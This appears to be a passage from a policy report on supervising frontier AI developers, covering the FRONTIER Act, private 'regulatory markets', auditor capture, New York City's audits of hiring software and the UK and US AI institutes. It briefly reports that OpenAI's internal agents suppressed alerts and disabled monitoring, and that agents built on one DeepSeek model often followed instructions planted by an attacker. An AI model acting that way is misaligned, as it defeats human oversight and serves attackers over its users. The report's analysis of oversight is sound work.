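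OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company's spokesperson listed the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including one that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Developers might conclude that disclosing less is safer. A legal duty to report incidents would leave them less choice, but California's current definition of an incident may not cover many of these.

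No court had ruled on the claims by late November. Even if California wins, the judgment may come years after the tests it concerns.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal for supervising these companies is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California. The bill counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes towards that total (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), so a developer can't stay below it by training a model in stages.

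According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), developers would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. BillTrack50 adds that the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

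The bill would create two kinds of outside reviewer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that an auditor would certify whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. For the largest developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that weakened its framework could still pass the audit, but the licensed organization could find the new framework inadequate.

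The bill had not become law by the start of December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees in July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

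They also disagree about state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The outline Trahan released on 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

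Companies have a reasonable case for uniform rules, since meeting more reporting deadlines does not make a model proportionally safer. But a federal law that blocks stronger state laws removes the quickest way to correct flaws in that federal law. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

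Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. None of the three speakers on Fiefia's panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

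| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Outside review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Commission or its experts can test models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosed if it happens | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State office oversees developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
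| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not passed, and under revision | Auditors for large developers, licensed organizations for the largest | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An evaluator each company chooses | None |

*Five sets of rules for developers of the most capable models.*

Requirements set by state law can also be removed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department and Elon Musk's xAI both later sued over Colorado's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

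### Regulatory markets

The licensed organizations in the FRONTIER Act resemble a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack accountability. They propose that private regulators do the detailed work under public control:

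1. The government sets an outcome. It might decide, for example, how much a model may raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, but must then follow that regulator's rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws licences from regulators that fail.

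Unlike an auditor, a private regulator in this system also writes the rules. It can replace a test when models start to recognise it, without waiting for a legislature. Competition gives it a reason to find methods that take developers less time. Anthropic, Clark's company, would be a customer in such a market, so he has an interest in its design, but the proposal would also subject the company to compulsory oversight.

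California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, was an early attempt to write a form of independent oversight of AI developers into law. Under the original bill, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Participation would have been voluntary. If a certifier had been too lenient, people harmed by a model would have found it harder to win compensation.

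### Lenient competition and capture

If developers choose their regulators, regulators can compete by being lenient. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $10 million a year through leniency, but would lose a licence worth $100 million if the government found out. Leniency pays unless the chance of discovery exceeds 10% a year. If the government investigates only after a disaster, and a disaster happens about once in 50 years, the chance of discovery is only about 2% a year. The government therefore has to inspect regulators routinely.

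*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of competing developers and regulators to compare two ways for a government to pay regulators. In the model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, developers learn to behave just well enough to satisfy their current regulator. The regulator then catches little and has less reason to invest in better methods. The second scheme, in which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught, works better in the model. But the government can use this scheme only if it can recognise such a failure.

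In Europe, competing private companies have long certified medical devices. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits and did not test the implants. EU law now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years.

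Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that a single public regulator can be captured too, as Beim's interviews at the New York Fed suggest. With several regulators, a government can compare their results and remove the worst without stopping oversight altogether. Fathom, which praised the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar argument for competing organizations whose licences the government can revoke.

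Regulators have more difficulty withdrawing an auditor's licence when there are few auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, which left four firms to audit most large American companies. Withdrawing a licence from any of those four would have disrupted hundreds of clients. AI evaluation could have the same problem sooner, because METR and a few other groups employ many of the people who can do the work.

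### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried compulsory audits of algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer cannot use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or employees unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

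The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8 (40 ÷ 50). The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit results from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

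The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially outweighs it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might believe its tool falls outside the rules, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called their paper *Null Compliance* because an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. Employers also had a reason not to publish a bad result, since applicants could use it in a discrimination case.

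State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, operators failed to route 75% of them correctly. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

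Frontier AI is easier to police in one way, because only a few companies train the largest models and regulators know who they are. But the same loophole exists wherever a company decides for itself whether a rule applies, for example by judging whether an incident is "critical" or a modification "substantial". The comptroller's staff found many more possible violations because they looked for them instead of waiting for complaints.

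### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when American accountants had largely supervised one another. It registers the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, sets standards for their audits, and can fine the firms or bar them from auditing those companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees on listed companies, so audit firms cannot cut its income.

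Brundage and colleagues propose a version for AI in which the government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want several tiers of accreditation and separate endorsements for specialties, which would suit AI auditing because a biology tester may know little about monitoring code. Auditors acting in good faith would have legal protection only if they followed established best practice.

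There is good evidence that inspection improves financial audits. Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms it could not. The firms it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the findings from Gujarat.

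Inspection alone has not made audits reliable. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. It chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Inspectors can also be captured by the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB staff leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which had hired one of their former colleagues. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the files that inspectors would read. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI audits could make such leaks less useful by choosing some audits at random and at the last moment.

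The PCAOB is also vulnerable to political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC. The measure failed in the Senate, but the SEC's new leadership replaced the PCAOB's chair that summer.

An inspector of AI auditors would need access to developers as well as to the auditors' files. A financial inspector can read an invoice that an auditor copied, but an AI inspector may have to rerun a test on the saved model to check whether the auditor did it properly. If developers could refuse access, the inspector would have the same problem as the auditors it supervises.

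Supervising auditors would also require a standard to judge them by. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures. He suggested building on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He is right that inspectors cannot fault an auditor for missing a requirement nobody has written, though CCIA's members might welcome the delay while experts agree on a standard. Inspectors could begin with simpler matters, such as whether the auditor disclosed its conflicts of interest, had the access it claimed and kept records that another team could check.

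California's AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a smaller first step. Auditors of AI systems would enrol with the state, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. A regulator would then know who the auditors are, but New York City's experience suggests that it would learn little about the quality of their work by waiting for complaints.

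### How politics changed the two government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already have some of the expertise that such supervision would need. Both began as AI safety institutes in November 2023, when the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Their governments have since renamed them and changed their priorities.

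The British institute grew out of a government task force with £100 million in initial funding. It had about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and later had more than 100. Several companies had agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet done so. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the full version of OpenAI's o1 before their release. They published their findings in November and December.

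In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. He said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, hacking and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. But its work narrowed less than the new name suggested, since it continued to study loss of human control and that July announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

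The American institute was smaller and more vulnerable to political change. The Biden administration created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress gave it $10 million for its first year. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks, and its staff faced possible job cuts across NIST.

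In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and announced that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He kept voluntary testing and made the institute the industry's main government contact for it. The institute was now to focus on national security risks, assess the abilities of foreign models and resist what he called burdensome foreign regulation. That autumn it compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

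That finding may well be correct and useful to customers. But the government had told the centre both to promote American AI and to assess its foreign competitors, so readers have reason to want someone else to repeat the tests. The same minister could also decide how much attention the centre gives to dangers from American models.

A statute would make either institute harder to redirect. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would authorise the American centre to develop guidance, standards and performance benchmarks, and to create testbeds with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that its sponsors had to reintroduce it after an earlier version cleared a committee in 2024. The bill's standards are voluntary, so the centre would still need developers' permission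 to test their models.
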